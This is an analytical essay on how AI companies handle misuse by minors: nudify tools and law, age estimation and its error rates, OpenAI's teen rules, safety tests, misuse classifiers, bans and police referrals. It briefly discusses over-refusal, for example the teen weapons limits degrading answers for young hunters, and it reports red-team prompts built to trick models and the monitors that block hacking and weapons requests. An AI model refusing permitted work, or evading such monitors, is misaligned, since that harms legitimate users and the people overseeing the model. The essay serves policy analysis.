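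In its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material (CSAM), calls for independent auditing before and after a tool's launch. Without it, regulators would have to take a company's word that its safeguards are adequate. An audit would also take little work, since it requires ten websites and one artificial photo.

The UK's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to supply nudification tools. It also gives platforms 48 hours to remove reported intimate images. Since February it has been an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. ISD's survey of the 163 accessible sites, which predates the Act, shows why the Act is difficult to enforce. Of the 14 companies ISD could identify behind the sites, none was registered solely in one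 country with transparent ownership rules.

The Australian government said in September 2025 that it would ban nudify tools. That month the online safety regulator, eSafety, formally warned a British company behind several popular services, and in November the company blocked Australian visitors. Australian pupils can still look for a competing service. Some schools in Australia have let pupils remove their photos from the yearbook, which leaves girls responsible for avoiding the harm.

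American law mostly punishes individuals or requires platforms to remove pictures. Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, but it places no duty on toolmakers. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws and found only five that explicitly address technology companies, and two of those laws deal with platforms and websites that distribute the images. Tennessee prohibits tools designed to make the images, while Arkansas allows its attorney general to sue developers whose tools lacked reasonable safeguards and were used to make them. A nudify app that nobody has used yet could therefore be illegal in Tennessee but not in Arkansas, while a photo editor that lacked safeguards and was used to make the images could be illegal only in Arkansas.

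Minnesota went further in May 2026 with a law that bars websites and apps from letting users nudify images. San Francisco's city attorney has closed ten sites, and some victims have sued operators for damages. Ding and colleagues compare such efforts to whack-a-mole because another tool soon replaces each one removed.

### Adults with lawful purposes

Limits that ignore age also restrict legal uses by adults. An adult may want a nude picture of herself, and an artist may have a model's permission to make one. A surgeon may want to show a patient the likely result of an operation. Photo-editing tools that refuse too readily would also reject swimwear shops' product photos and parents' beach photos.

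Restricting nudify services for users of all ages would prevent little legitimate use. ISD found that these services advertise with phrases such as "any woman" and "ex-girlfriends", which suggests that their business doesn't depend on consent. A ban on undressing real people would also leave adults free to make erotic pictures of invented characters. If the person in the photo is a child, consent can't make a sexually explicit picture legal.

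An exception for consenting adults is possible, but ticking a box isn't enough. A service could ask the person in the photo for a live selfie and compare the two faces. It would also have to check that this person was an adult, so the few people who wanted the exception would still need an age check. The service would then hold their faces, ages and nude pictures together, which would be disastrous in a data breach. Some adults would rightly decide that the exception wasn't worth the risk.

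Still, a general age check would affect far more adults than a refusal to undress real people would. Everyone would have to prove their age, including people who only want help with a spreadsheet, while the refusal affects only users who ask the tool to undress someone.

The objection is strongest against restricting open-weight models in general. Artists, small companies and researchers use them for many legal purposes, and a ban would not delete the copies people already have. Restrictions on nudify services, and on sharing variants made to depict real people without their consent, would not affect most of those uses and would cover the ready-made tools that a 13-year-old is most likely to find.

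## Estimating whether a user is a child

After refusing a harmful request, a company may act differently if the user is 13 rather than 30. It has to judge the user's age from a typed birth date, a document, a selfie, a pattern of use, or information from a phone or a parent. These methods of age assurance fail in different ways, and companies have published few error rates for them.

### Birth dates, documents, phones and parents

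With self-declaration, users enter a date of birth that nobody verifies. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment from the nonprofit Common Sense Media, registered accounts with ages from 13 to 19, and ChatGPT never asked them for proof. Someone who claims to be 14 is still probably a minor, because the claim leads to a more restricted service and people usually have little to gain by making it falsely. A claim to be 19 is much weaker evidence that the user is an adult, because children have a reason to make it.

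In an identity document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence, and the checking company reads the date of birth and usually compares the photo with a live selfie. This gives an exact age, but it works better for proving that someone is an adult than that someone is a child. Many 13-year-olds have no photo identification, so a user who provides none could be a child or an adult who chose not to.

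A phone can also supply a user's age range. A parent enters the child's age when setting up the phone, and the operating system or app store then gives apps a range, such as 13 to 15, without a name or birth date. There seem to be no published error rates for these signals. They are only as accurate as what somebody entered at setup, and a child with a parent's old phone may still appear to be an adult. They also don't help with a nudify website whose operator never requests them.

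In parental linking, a parent opens an account and connects it to the teenager's. Adult users would rarely bother to link their accounts to a parent's, so a link is good evidence that the user is a minor, but the lack of one is little evidence that the user is an adult. On ChatGPT, the teenager chooses whether to link and can unlink at any time. OpenAI requires parental permission for users under 18, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT doesn't check for it at sign-up. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the account holder can complete the age check, so a parent can't verify a child's age on the child's behalf.

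### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation doesn't need to identify the person in a selfie. The software finds the face, compares it with patterns learned from photos of people of known age, and estimates an age, such as 19.4 years. The company then compares the estimate with a threshold.

NIST, the US government's standards agency, tests age-estimation software that developers submit. NIST reports that in 2014 the best algorithm was off by 4.3 years on average, and only 67% of its estimates were within five years of the true age. In February 2026, a leading algorithm was off by 2.5 years for West African men and 2.9 years for West African women (Biometric Update, *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*).

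Even an error of two and a half years is too large to separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds reliably, so companies add a buffer. NIST tests Challenge 25, the buffer that British shops use for alcohol. With this buffer, the important error is mistaking a minor for someone over 25. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) measures how often the software does this for ages 14 to 17.

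The lowest rate as of May 2026 was 1.7%, give or take a percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. This is an average, so the rate for 17-year-olds is probably higher. The rate also varies widely by supplier. In the first round of tests, in 2024, it ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% on photos from immigration interviews, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*.

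The buffer is a nuisance for young adults, since a 20-year-old who looks 20 will have to show a document every time. The software can also wrongly judge older people to be too young, and does so more often for some groups than others. One new algorithm in the May 2026 results made this mistake with 6% of women and 12.8% of men, and these were among the best results so far.

Age estimation may be less accurate on a selfie taken in a bedroom than on the photos NIST uses, which are visa photos, police mugshots, immigration interview photos and webcam images from border crossings. The border images are probably the closest to a selfie at home because they often have bad lighting or an awkward angle. In the 2024 tests, the lowest rate at which software mistook minors for people over 25 was 13% on border images, nearly three times the lowest rate on interview photos. NIST's tests also don't cover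 attempts to fool the camera.

Software is even worse at telling younger children from older ones. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that in October 2024 the most accurate algorithm for 13- to 16-year-olds was off by 1.88 years on average and correctly placed only 57% of them in that age group. A company therefore can't rely on a selfie to tell whether a child has reached the age of criminal responsibility.

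An older photo of the same person, taken at a known age, improves the estimate. In NIST's tests, it reduced one algorithm's average error from 3.02 years to 1.99. But a company using this method would have to obtain or keep old photos of children, which is a serious drawback when the average error falls by only about one year.

### How OpenAI predicts age

Age prediction from behaviour needs no camera. OpenAI began using it on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model's inputs include the account's age, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. An account used heavily after school, with many questions about quadratic equations, probably looks like a young user's, but a maths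 teacher's account could show the same pattern.

The age prediction can override the birth date a user gave at signup, and the prediction can change later. If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, the account stays open but moves to ChatGPT for Teens, which applies OpenAI's U18 rules. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes this move as automatic. The user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

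An adult who has been given the teenagers' version can keep using it or appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. It gives OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the images.

OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about a user's age or has incomplete information. Its chief executive made the same promise before the launch, in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025).

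OpenAI has not published the system's error rates. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT every week, that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. The system may have improved since then. OpenAI replied that it performs to industry standards and that no such system can be foolproof.

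The 12% also doesn't include adults classed as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode who saw the check needed to leave it as an invasion of privacy. Complaints like these show that the error happens, but not how often.

The Youth AI Safety Institute found the opposite problem. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then posed as young adolescents for seven days. They entered about 1,000 prompts across more than 160 chats, on topics like locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts into teen mode, even when testers said they were 13 and its replies acknowledged this.

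That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promised default for doubtful cases, since a week-old account whose user claims to be in middle school seems clearly doubtful. The test is weaker evidence about real 13-year-olds, though, because the model relies partly on long-term patterns and these accounts had only a week of history. The accounts were also all in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that it takes money from makers of some of the products it evaluates, but says it keeps full editorial independence.

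OpenAI could apply its U18 rules as soon as a user mentions being 13. Some of these users would be adults who are joking or writing a story with a 13-year-old narrator, but the mistake would inconvenience them only slightly, and they could correct it.

Mistakes have more serious consequences at companies that exclude young users. Meta recently blocked more than 750,000 accounts in Australia that it judged to belong to children under 16, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). That number doesn't measure the accuracy of Meta's system, since some of the accounts may have belonged to older people and Meta may have missed many younger ones. Anthropic limits its consumer service to adults and has no version for teenagers, so an adult it mistakes for a minor could lose their account.

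### How often a flag is right

How far a company can trust a flag depends on the predictor's error rate and on the share of users who are minors. For example, a service might have 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of them belonging to minors, and a predictor that is right 90% of the time for both minors and adults. The predictor would flag 90,000 of the 100,000 minors, but it would also wrongly flag 90,000 of the 900,000 adults, so only half of the flagged users would be minors.

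ChatGPT may have a similar mix of users, since 100 million teenagers would be about 10% of its more than one billion weekly users.

Now suppose the company applies the predictor only to users it has caught making one kind of harmful request, and 60% of them are minors. Of 1,000 such users, the predictor correctly flags 540 minors and wrongly flags 40 adults. A flag is now right about 93% of the time, although the predictor is no better than before.

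In general, if *p* is the share of minors in the group, *s* the share of minors whom the predictor flags and *f* the share of adults whom it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Illustrative group | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 accounts, 10% minors | 90,000 | 90,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 users caught making one kind of request, 60% minors | 540 | 40 | 93% |
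| The same 1,000 users, with a predictor that flags 60% of the minors and 30% of the adults | 360 | 120 | 75% |

The first two rows are for a hypothetical predictor that is wrong equally often about minors and adults. Real systems may have different error rates for the two groups, especially if the company treats doubtful cases as minors. A predictor that flagged 95% of minors and 20% of adults would miss fewer children, but only about a third of the users it flagged across the whole service would be minors.

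The figures in the second row also hold only if the predictor works as well on misusers as on everyone else. A boy who wants a fake nude of a classmate has more reason than most boys to give a false birth date. Some of the adults who ask for such pictures are 18 or 19 and still at school, so they will be hard for the model to distinguish from minors. The third row shows a possible result, in which a quarter of the flagged users are adults and 240 of the 520 unflagged users are minors.

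Finally, the 60% figure is invented. The true share of minors probably differs a lot between requests for fake nudes of classmates and requests for help with hacking. If only 5% of the people making a certain request were minors, two-thirds of the flags would be wrong even with the 90% predictor.

A company can estimate this share from the percentage of users the predictor flags. In the second row, it flags 580 of the 1,000 users, or 58%. Subtracting the 10% error rate and dividing by 0.8, the difference between the rates at which it flags children and adults, gives 60%. But this works only if the company knows how often the predictor is wrong about these users. To find out, it would need to check the ages of a sample of them, and users who have just broken the rules may be unwilling to cooperate.

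### What a wrong guess costs

When the only consequence of flagging a user as a child is more protection, it makes sense to lean towards flagging, even if half the flags are wrong. If OpenAI mistakes a 34-year-old for a minor and tones down the violence in her stories, she is annoyed but can correct the mistake with a selfie, whereas a 14-year-old mistaken for an adult loses protections meant for him.

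The same guess can do much more damage when it determines how a company responds to misuse. Suppose a company warns minors for a request that would get an adult banned. An adult abuser mistaken for a child then keeps the account and can try again. The company may also ban a child it mistakes for an adult, and may describe the child to the police as an adult. It therefore needs better evidence of age to report a user or treat one leniently than to add extra protection.

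Contacting parents can also do serious harm if the user is an adult mistaken for a child. Altman wrote that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of an under-18 user who was having suicidal thoughts, or the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent. This might save a teenager's life. But if the user were actually a 22-year-old living at home, the company could reveal their suicidal thoughts to their family.

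Treating children more leniently would also give adults a reason to pose as children. Most age checks would not catch these adults, because the checks are designed to detect minors who claim to be adults. A user who registers as a 15-year-old simply gets the restricted version. The company could require proof of age before treating a user more leniently, but many real 15-year-olds would have no document to show, and asking for selfies from children who have just tried to make sexual images is also undesirable.

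Some accounts are shared, so even a correct guess about the account holder's age doesn't prove who typed a particular request. OpenAI stops predicting an account's age once its user has verified their age. If a father verifies the account on the family tablet, his 12-year-old daughter will get the adult version whenever she uses it, whatever she writes. Without verification, the account may contain both tax questions and homework, and the model has to give it a single age. Estimating age separately for each conversation would avoid this problem, but a few messages contain much less evidence than months of use.

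When people use a service without logging in, the company has no stated age and little or no history for them. It can apply its U18 rules to all such visitors, and adults only have to log in to avoid those rules. It can also limit risky functions, such as editing photos of people, to users with accounts.

### Privacy objections

To predict users' ages, a company has to analyse what they do and talk about. Altman compares conversations with AI to those with a doctor or a lawyer, and wants them to have similar legal protection. Few people would want their doctor's notes searched for clues about something they hadn't asked about. However, OpenAI already has the conversations, its automated systems already monitor them for serious misuse, and it says the prediction draws on "general topics" rather than particular statements. Even so, the prediction adds personal information that the user never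 chose to give.

Users can email OpenAI to object to the predictions, though the objection may not succeed. The only other way to stop the predictions is to verify their age, if that option is available for their account. Verification requires more data collection, because users have to give Persona a selfie or a document.

Altman called asking for identification "a privacy compromise for adults" but thought it worthwhile. Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days, and users may cover the number on an identity card. If Persona keeps to this, a thief could steal about a week's uploads rather than several years' worth, though a face or passport is harder to replace than a password.

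Proton, which sells privacy-focused services, argues that ChatGPT for Teens could make it normal for people of any age to give up information about their identity and behaviour to use a chatbot. Proton has a commercial interest in this argument, since it offers a rival assistant that doesn't estimate age. But the worry is reasonable, because people who are used to showing a passport to use a chatbot may also show one to a site with much worse security.

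A phone or an independent service could confirm only that the user is over 18, so that the chatbot company never receives a name, a face or a birth date. Fewer companies would then hold identity documents, but people would have to trust those few more. This approach would help adults most, because only they can prove they are over 18.

Children who misuse a system also have a privacy interest. If a company stores a predicted age next to a refused request, it can create a record that somebody who was probably 13 tried to make a sexual picture of a classmate. The prediction may be wrong, and the record could leak or turn up in a court case years later. To detect repeat attempts by the same user, the company has to keep some record, but it can limit who sees it and set a date for deleting it.

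## How chatbot rules and enforcement treat users under 18

When ChatGPT's age prediction classes a user as a minor, OpenAI's U18 rules change what the chatbot will discuss. Most of the rules are meant to protect that user. They have much less effect on what happens when the user tries to hurt somebody else, and most of the enforcement is the same for minors and adults.

### What the rules for teenagers cover

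OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the general rulebook for its models, combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts a hard limit on bomb-making instructions with the default against abusive language, which users can lift by asking the chatbot to roast them. A roast is aimed only at the person who asked for it, but if a 14-year-old wants insults to post about a classmate, the target matters more than the user's age.

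In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. According to *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the model should put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and encourage them to seek support from people offline. It should take extra care with self-harm, sexual or violent content, romantic roleplay, dangerous activities, drugs, body image and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

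Nearly all of this is about danger to the user. The item on secrets could also cover danger to others, such as when a boy asks ChatGPT not to tell anyone about the knife in his bag. But ChatGPT is supposed to respond by urging him to talk to a trusted adult or, if the risk is imminent, to call the emergency services. That works for a teenager who is frightened by what he might do, but much less well if he wants to do it.

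ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, added stricter rules on emotional attachment. The chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI also added a warning against uploading private or sensitive images, which is useful for a girl about to share a picture of herself. A similar reminder about other people's pictures could reach a boy just before he tries to edit a classmate's photo.

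OpenAI has also written teen safety policies for other developers to use with gpt-oss-safeguard, its open-weight model for classifying content. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists six: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services. There is no policy on bullying, sexual deepfakes of classmates or hacking. OpenAI calls the six a starting point and encourages developers to add their own, but a small company that adopts only these will have no labels for much of what child misusers do.

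Other companies differ mainly in which young people they allow to use their chatbots. Anthropic allows no one under 18, so a 14-year-old can lose his account whatever he was using it for. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Google has let teenagers use its chatbot since 2023, and xAI's terms have allowed them to use Grok from 13 with a parent's permission. In October 2025 Meta said that its AI would give teenagers answers suited to a PG-13 film. Film ratings are meant to guide what young people see, so this standard is of little help when a teenager is using the chatbot to write a threat.

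### What the tests measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, includes tests of how well the model follows the U18 rules in six categories: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods together with dangerous activities. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six, and improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that gore was the only category in the card's safe-completion tests where the model still had much room to improve.

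None of the six assesses whether the model helps a teenager harm someone else. A model could get full marks and still help a 15-year-old write a threatening letter to a girl in his class. KORA, an outside list of risks to children, does include hacking and criminal behaviour.

Other tests in the card cover violence and hacking but don't separate users by age. In one, automated attackers wrote prompts to trick the model into helping, and few 13-year-olds would write prompts like these. GPT-6 Astra refused 98.3% of the prompts about severe violence and 91.5% of those about hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 48.3% and 59.0%. The attackers had designed the prompts to beat older models, so the comparison overstates the newer model's improvement.

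On hacking requests based on real chats, the share of safe responses fell slightly, from 98.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.0% for GPT-6 Astra. This result may be more relevant to teenagers because the test is closer to what the Japanese boys did. They seem to have asked ChatGPT for help with code rather than attacked its safeguards. The test measures the model without the extra filters that OpenAI uses in its products, so fewer unsafe answers would reach users.

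### Weapons, and age as a warning sign

The clearest case of an age-specific rule that could prevent harm to others is a recent one from OpenAI. On 30 October 2026, the company announced that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI was also working to apply these stricter limits to users it predicted were under 18, "even if their chats show no signs of violent intent."

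Being under 18 therefore has the same effect as a warning sign in an adult's chats. The limits reduce the practical information ChatGPT gives about weapons (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*) and apply even to a question that "appears harmless" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*). They also cover security systems (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards*), which probably means locks, alarms and guards rather than computer security, since the announcement is about violence.

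A 16-year-old who hunts with her family or competes in target shooting will get worse answers because of this rule. That is over-refusal, but she loses little because she can ask her parents or a coach. An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor loses just as little. The rule also works without requiring anyone to decide whether a particular boy is dangerous.

Under a separate limit in the announcement, ChatGPT will give users of all ages less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them, even if the information is available elsewhere online. This seems right, because an interest in past attackers is a concern in adults as well as minors.

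OpenAI has announced no comparable change to its rules on harassment or hacking. A stricter teen rule on harassment would probably add little, since the model should refuse to help a user of any age torment a classmate. A general restriction on hacking help would shut out young programmers with legitimate questions.

### How a written policy becomes a label

Enforcing all these rules requires software that can recognise a violation. Companies have traditionally built misuse classifiers by having people label thousands of messages according to the policy and then training a model on their decisions. If the company changes the policy, people have to relabel examples and retrain the model.

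A developer using gpt-oss-safeguard gives the model a policy, written as a prompt, along with the message to check. The model reasons about whether the message fits the policy and returns a label. The developer's product then acts on the label, for example by blocking the message or sending it to a human reviewer. The developer can change the policy by editing the text. OpenAI says developers often struggle to turn a safety goal into precise rules, which can lead to gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering.

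Suppose the policy is to flag any message that threatens violence against a real person. A pupil writes that he is going to kill his friend for eating his chips. The friend is real, killing is violent, and the pupil has stated an intention, so a model that follows the policy literally will flag the message. The developer can add an exception for obvious exaggeration, but whether the exaggeration is obvious depends on the friendship, the tone and what happened at lunch, and the message contains hardly any of this. If the exception is too broad, the model will miss a serious threat made in a joking tone.

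Fiction causes a similar problem. A policy that exempts stories lets a pupil write horror for an English assignment, but a story set in his own school, with his teachers' real names, could be homework, a joke or a plan. Insults are difficult because the same words can do different amounts of harm. Teenagers who play games together can tell each other to die several times an evening without anyone minding, but the same message is dangerous harassment when someone sends it every night to a girl who has been self-harming.

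Slang makes these problems worse because it changes faster than policies and training data. It is also uncertain how well the model works in other languages. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* finds that the model does as well as the models it is based on in an exam translated into 14 languages, but cautions that this doesn't directly test how well it classifies content under a policy. It could still misread a 13-year-old's sarcasm in German, for example.

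### False alarms in schools

American schools have monitored pupils' writing for years, and their records show how often such software is wrong. Gaggle, one of the best-known systems, scans pupils' school accounts. According to Lawrence Public Schools, a district in Kansas, it looks for signs of problems including self-harm, drug abuse, cyberbullying and credible threats against others. Trained staff review the possible problems the software finds before the school gets an alert.

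The system sent Lawrence more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, according to an Associated Press article republished by MarketBeat. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. So roughly 400 alerts deserved attention.

That error rate is high for a system in which people have already reviewed the flags. But it covers all types of alert, so the rate for threats against others could be higher or lower. It also doesn't show how many real threats the software missed. The companies don't publish their false-alarm rates, so the public learns them only if a school does its own count.

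Two false alarms for every real problem may be acceptable if checking an alert means a short chat with a counsellor. In Lawrence, checking alerts was more disruptive at first. The system produced nearly 190 alerts within weeks of its launch in late November 2023, many of them outside school hours, and the superintendent apologised to staff who had not had enough training (Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students computer use has inundated district*). According to a News From The States column citing the student newspaper, administrators called in nearly a whole photography class to explain their art portfolios.

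Older software made cruder mistakes. Herold (2019) reported in Education Week on a Texas school district that had hired a company to monitor public social media posts, including those by adults. The company alerted the superintendent and the district's chief of police to a 31-year-old woman's tweet about her cats, which read "I would die for you." A modern language model would probably understand the tweet if it saw her other posts, but it would have as much trouble as the old software if it saw only that sentence.

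A chatbot company is less able than a school to check an alert. A teacher can ask a pupil about a story and knows whether the class was studying Stephen King. The company's reviewers see only an account and some text. If they report a false alarm to the authorities, a child may face an involuntary psychiatric examination. Sam Boyd of the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, says many children remember these examinations as traumatic.

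### Signals that follow the user

GPT-6 Astra works with a safeguard called "safety context", which makes up for the missing context in a single message by combining safety signals from different conversations. A question about a school's opening hours seems harmless by itself, but not if the user wrote about revenge on his classmates the previous evening. OpenAI tested the safeguard on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intentions aren't clear from any single message, and found that GPT-6 Astra did significantly better than its predecessor.

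A related mechanism changes how readily the model refuses requests that have both harmful and harmless uses. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more of these requests when the company's systems flag a user as potentially high risk. The model's threshold for refusing other users' requests stays the same.

The two mechanisms could help in cases like Bandai Channel, where a request for help with code looked harmless when its purpose was unknown. If a boy has already asked about getting into other people's accounts, the system could treat his next programming question with more suspicion. The company doesn't need to know his age to do this, and other teenagers can still ask about code. But it only works if he has already revealed something about his intent to the chatbot, and a boy who finds the weakness himself, as the Bandai suspect did, may reveal nothing.

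The same memory can make a false alarm last longer. A 13-year-old who jokes about poisoning a teacher might find the chatbot unhelpful with her chemistry homework the next day and not know why. On a family tablet, one child's chats could affect the answers another gets. A signal that expires after a few weeks without further trouble would suit young users, whose moods and interests change quickly.

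Requests about hacking or biological or chemical weapons also go through a separate monitor. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about one of these subjects. If it is, a slower model classifies the risk, if any, that the response poses and blocks the response if the risk is high. OpenAI has to detect cruel messages and fake nudes by other means.

### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens after its software flags an account for possible violence. Trained staff read the conversation, the messages around it and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal.

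| Step | What triggers it | Does it cover harm to others? | Effect of being under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A request that could help someone do harm | Yes | Stricter on weapons and on the U18 topics |
| Ending the chat (announced in October 2026) | Signs that the user is fixating on violence | Yes | None stated |
| Human review | An automated flag | Yes | None stated |
| Notice to parents | Acute distress, an eating disorder or a breach of the violence rules | Violence only | Applies only to teenagers with linked accounts |
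| Ban | A reviewer finds a serious enough violation | Yes | None stated |
| CyberTipline report | The company knows of apparent CSAM | Yes | No exception in US law |
| Police referral | An imminent and credible risk to others | Yes | None stated |

The table has no row for a warning because OpenAI describes going straight from review to a ban in cases of violence. It calls its policy on using its tools to assist violence "zero-tolerance". Ending a chat is the closest step to a warning, and it would happen immediately, which is an advantage with teenagers. For hacking, OpenAI has more intermediate steps before suspending or banning an account, such as monitoring it more closely, blocking more of its requests or restricting its access to the strongest capabilities.

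This graduated approach would also suit most young misusers. A boy whose access shrinks after a second attempt learns that someone has noticed, and he still has an account he doesn't want to lose. After a ban, he has nothing to lose with that company and may move to one that doesn't monitor its users. Banning him also doesn't let any adult know what he was doing. OpenAI says most enforcement, including bans for violence, takes place directly between the company and the user.

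Many children will use OpenAI's models through another company's app, such as a homework helper. The app's developer can attach an identifier to each user's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one pupil without affecting the others. The identifier is optional, and without it OpenAI may have to choose between restricting the whole app and relying on the developer to find the pupil.

### Reports that US law requires

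OpenAI has less choice about reporting child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires a company to report an apparent offence once it has actual knowledge of it, and then to keep the reported material for a year. The law doesn't require companies to search for offences. OpenAI's reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which the company's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists as a partner.

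The statute makes no exception for offenders who are children. A large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time, but it loses almost nothing by reporting a 13-year-old. Its lawyers will therefore probably advise it to report doubtful cases, such as a fake nude that may not be explicit enough to meet the federal definition.

But the duty applies only if there is something to report. If a boy uploads an ordinary photo of a classmate and the tool refuses to undress her, no sexual picture exists. Under the statute, a company "may" report an offence that seems planned or imminent, so it has some discretion here. A cautious lawyer could object that an attempt is already a crime. Still, a company that refuses the request has some discretion to respond to a first attempt with a warning, and it loses most of that discretion once its tool has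 produced the picture.

The law also lets the company decide much of what a report contains. The company could state that the user is probably about 14, how it estimated that age, and whether this was a first attempt. These details would help the police decide whether to send a detective or phone a parent, provided they treat the age as an estimate.

### Police referrals after Tumbler Ridge

Federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material, but no similar statute requires a chatbot company to report a user who seems to be planning violence, so OpenAI sets its own threshold for contacting the police. This practice became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI wrote in a blog post that human reviewers read conversations in which users seem to intend to harm others and may inform the police (heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*).

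Police say an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned the attacker's account eight months earlier without telling the police. The attacker may still have been 17 when the company banned the account.

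About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account, and some wanted to contact the police, according to the law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, which relies on Wall Street Journal reporting. Edelson has sued OpenAI, so it has an interest in this version. Managers decided that the account did not meet OpenAI's threshold of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

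O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had found no credible and imminent planning. Several months before the letter, OpenAI had made its criteria for referring accounts to the police more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date to ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

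The new criteria were therefore probably in place before the shooting, but they didn't help because OpenAI had already closed the case. A company that lowers its threshold could review again the accounts it banned in the previous year. These would be relatively few, and its staff would already have read the conversations.

The ban also failed because the attacker had a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders had missed. OpenAI discovered the account after the police released the attacker's name. The company promised to improve that system and to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. It also offered to develop good practice with the Canadian government, including "unique considerations for youth", but didn't explain in its letter what these might be.

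Since then the company has given one figure, which Bot Mutiny reports as over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. That is slightly more than two a day, or about one for every five million weekly users. The company gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals concerned minors, how many were false alarms or what the police did about them.

After a shooting, companies face strong pressure to report more cases to the authorities. Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argues that regulation should start with transparency instead. Under his proposal, companies would have to publish their standards for escalating cases and the yearly total of their disclosures to the authorities. Governments could then set a uniform standard if the companies' standards seemed too strict. OpenAI plans a Community Safety Report for 2027, according to Constantin.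 The report would be more useful if it broke down referrals by age group and gave the share that police found groundless.

Calling the police and doing nothing are both especially poor responses when the user is a teenager. Many young people who write about violence are not about to commit any, but someone should still talk to them. Lowering the threshold for calling the police involves officers in more of these cases, while raising it means more of them get no response.

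### Telling the parents

Parents can fill some of this gap. They can lock up a gun, take away a phone or recognise that their child is writing a short story, all without proof of a crime. OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025, with alerts for possible acute distress, but these covered only danger to the teenager. In July 2026 the company said it would also notify parents with linked accounts if their child broke its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*).

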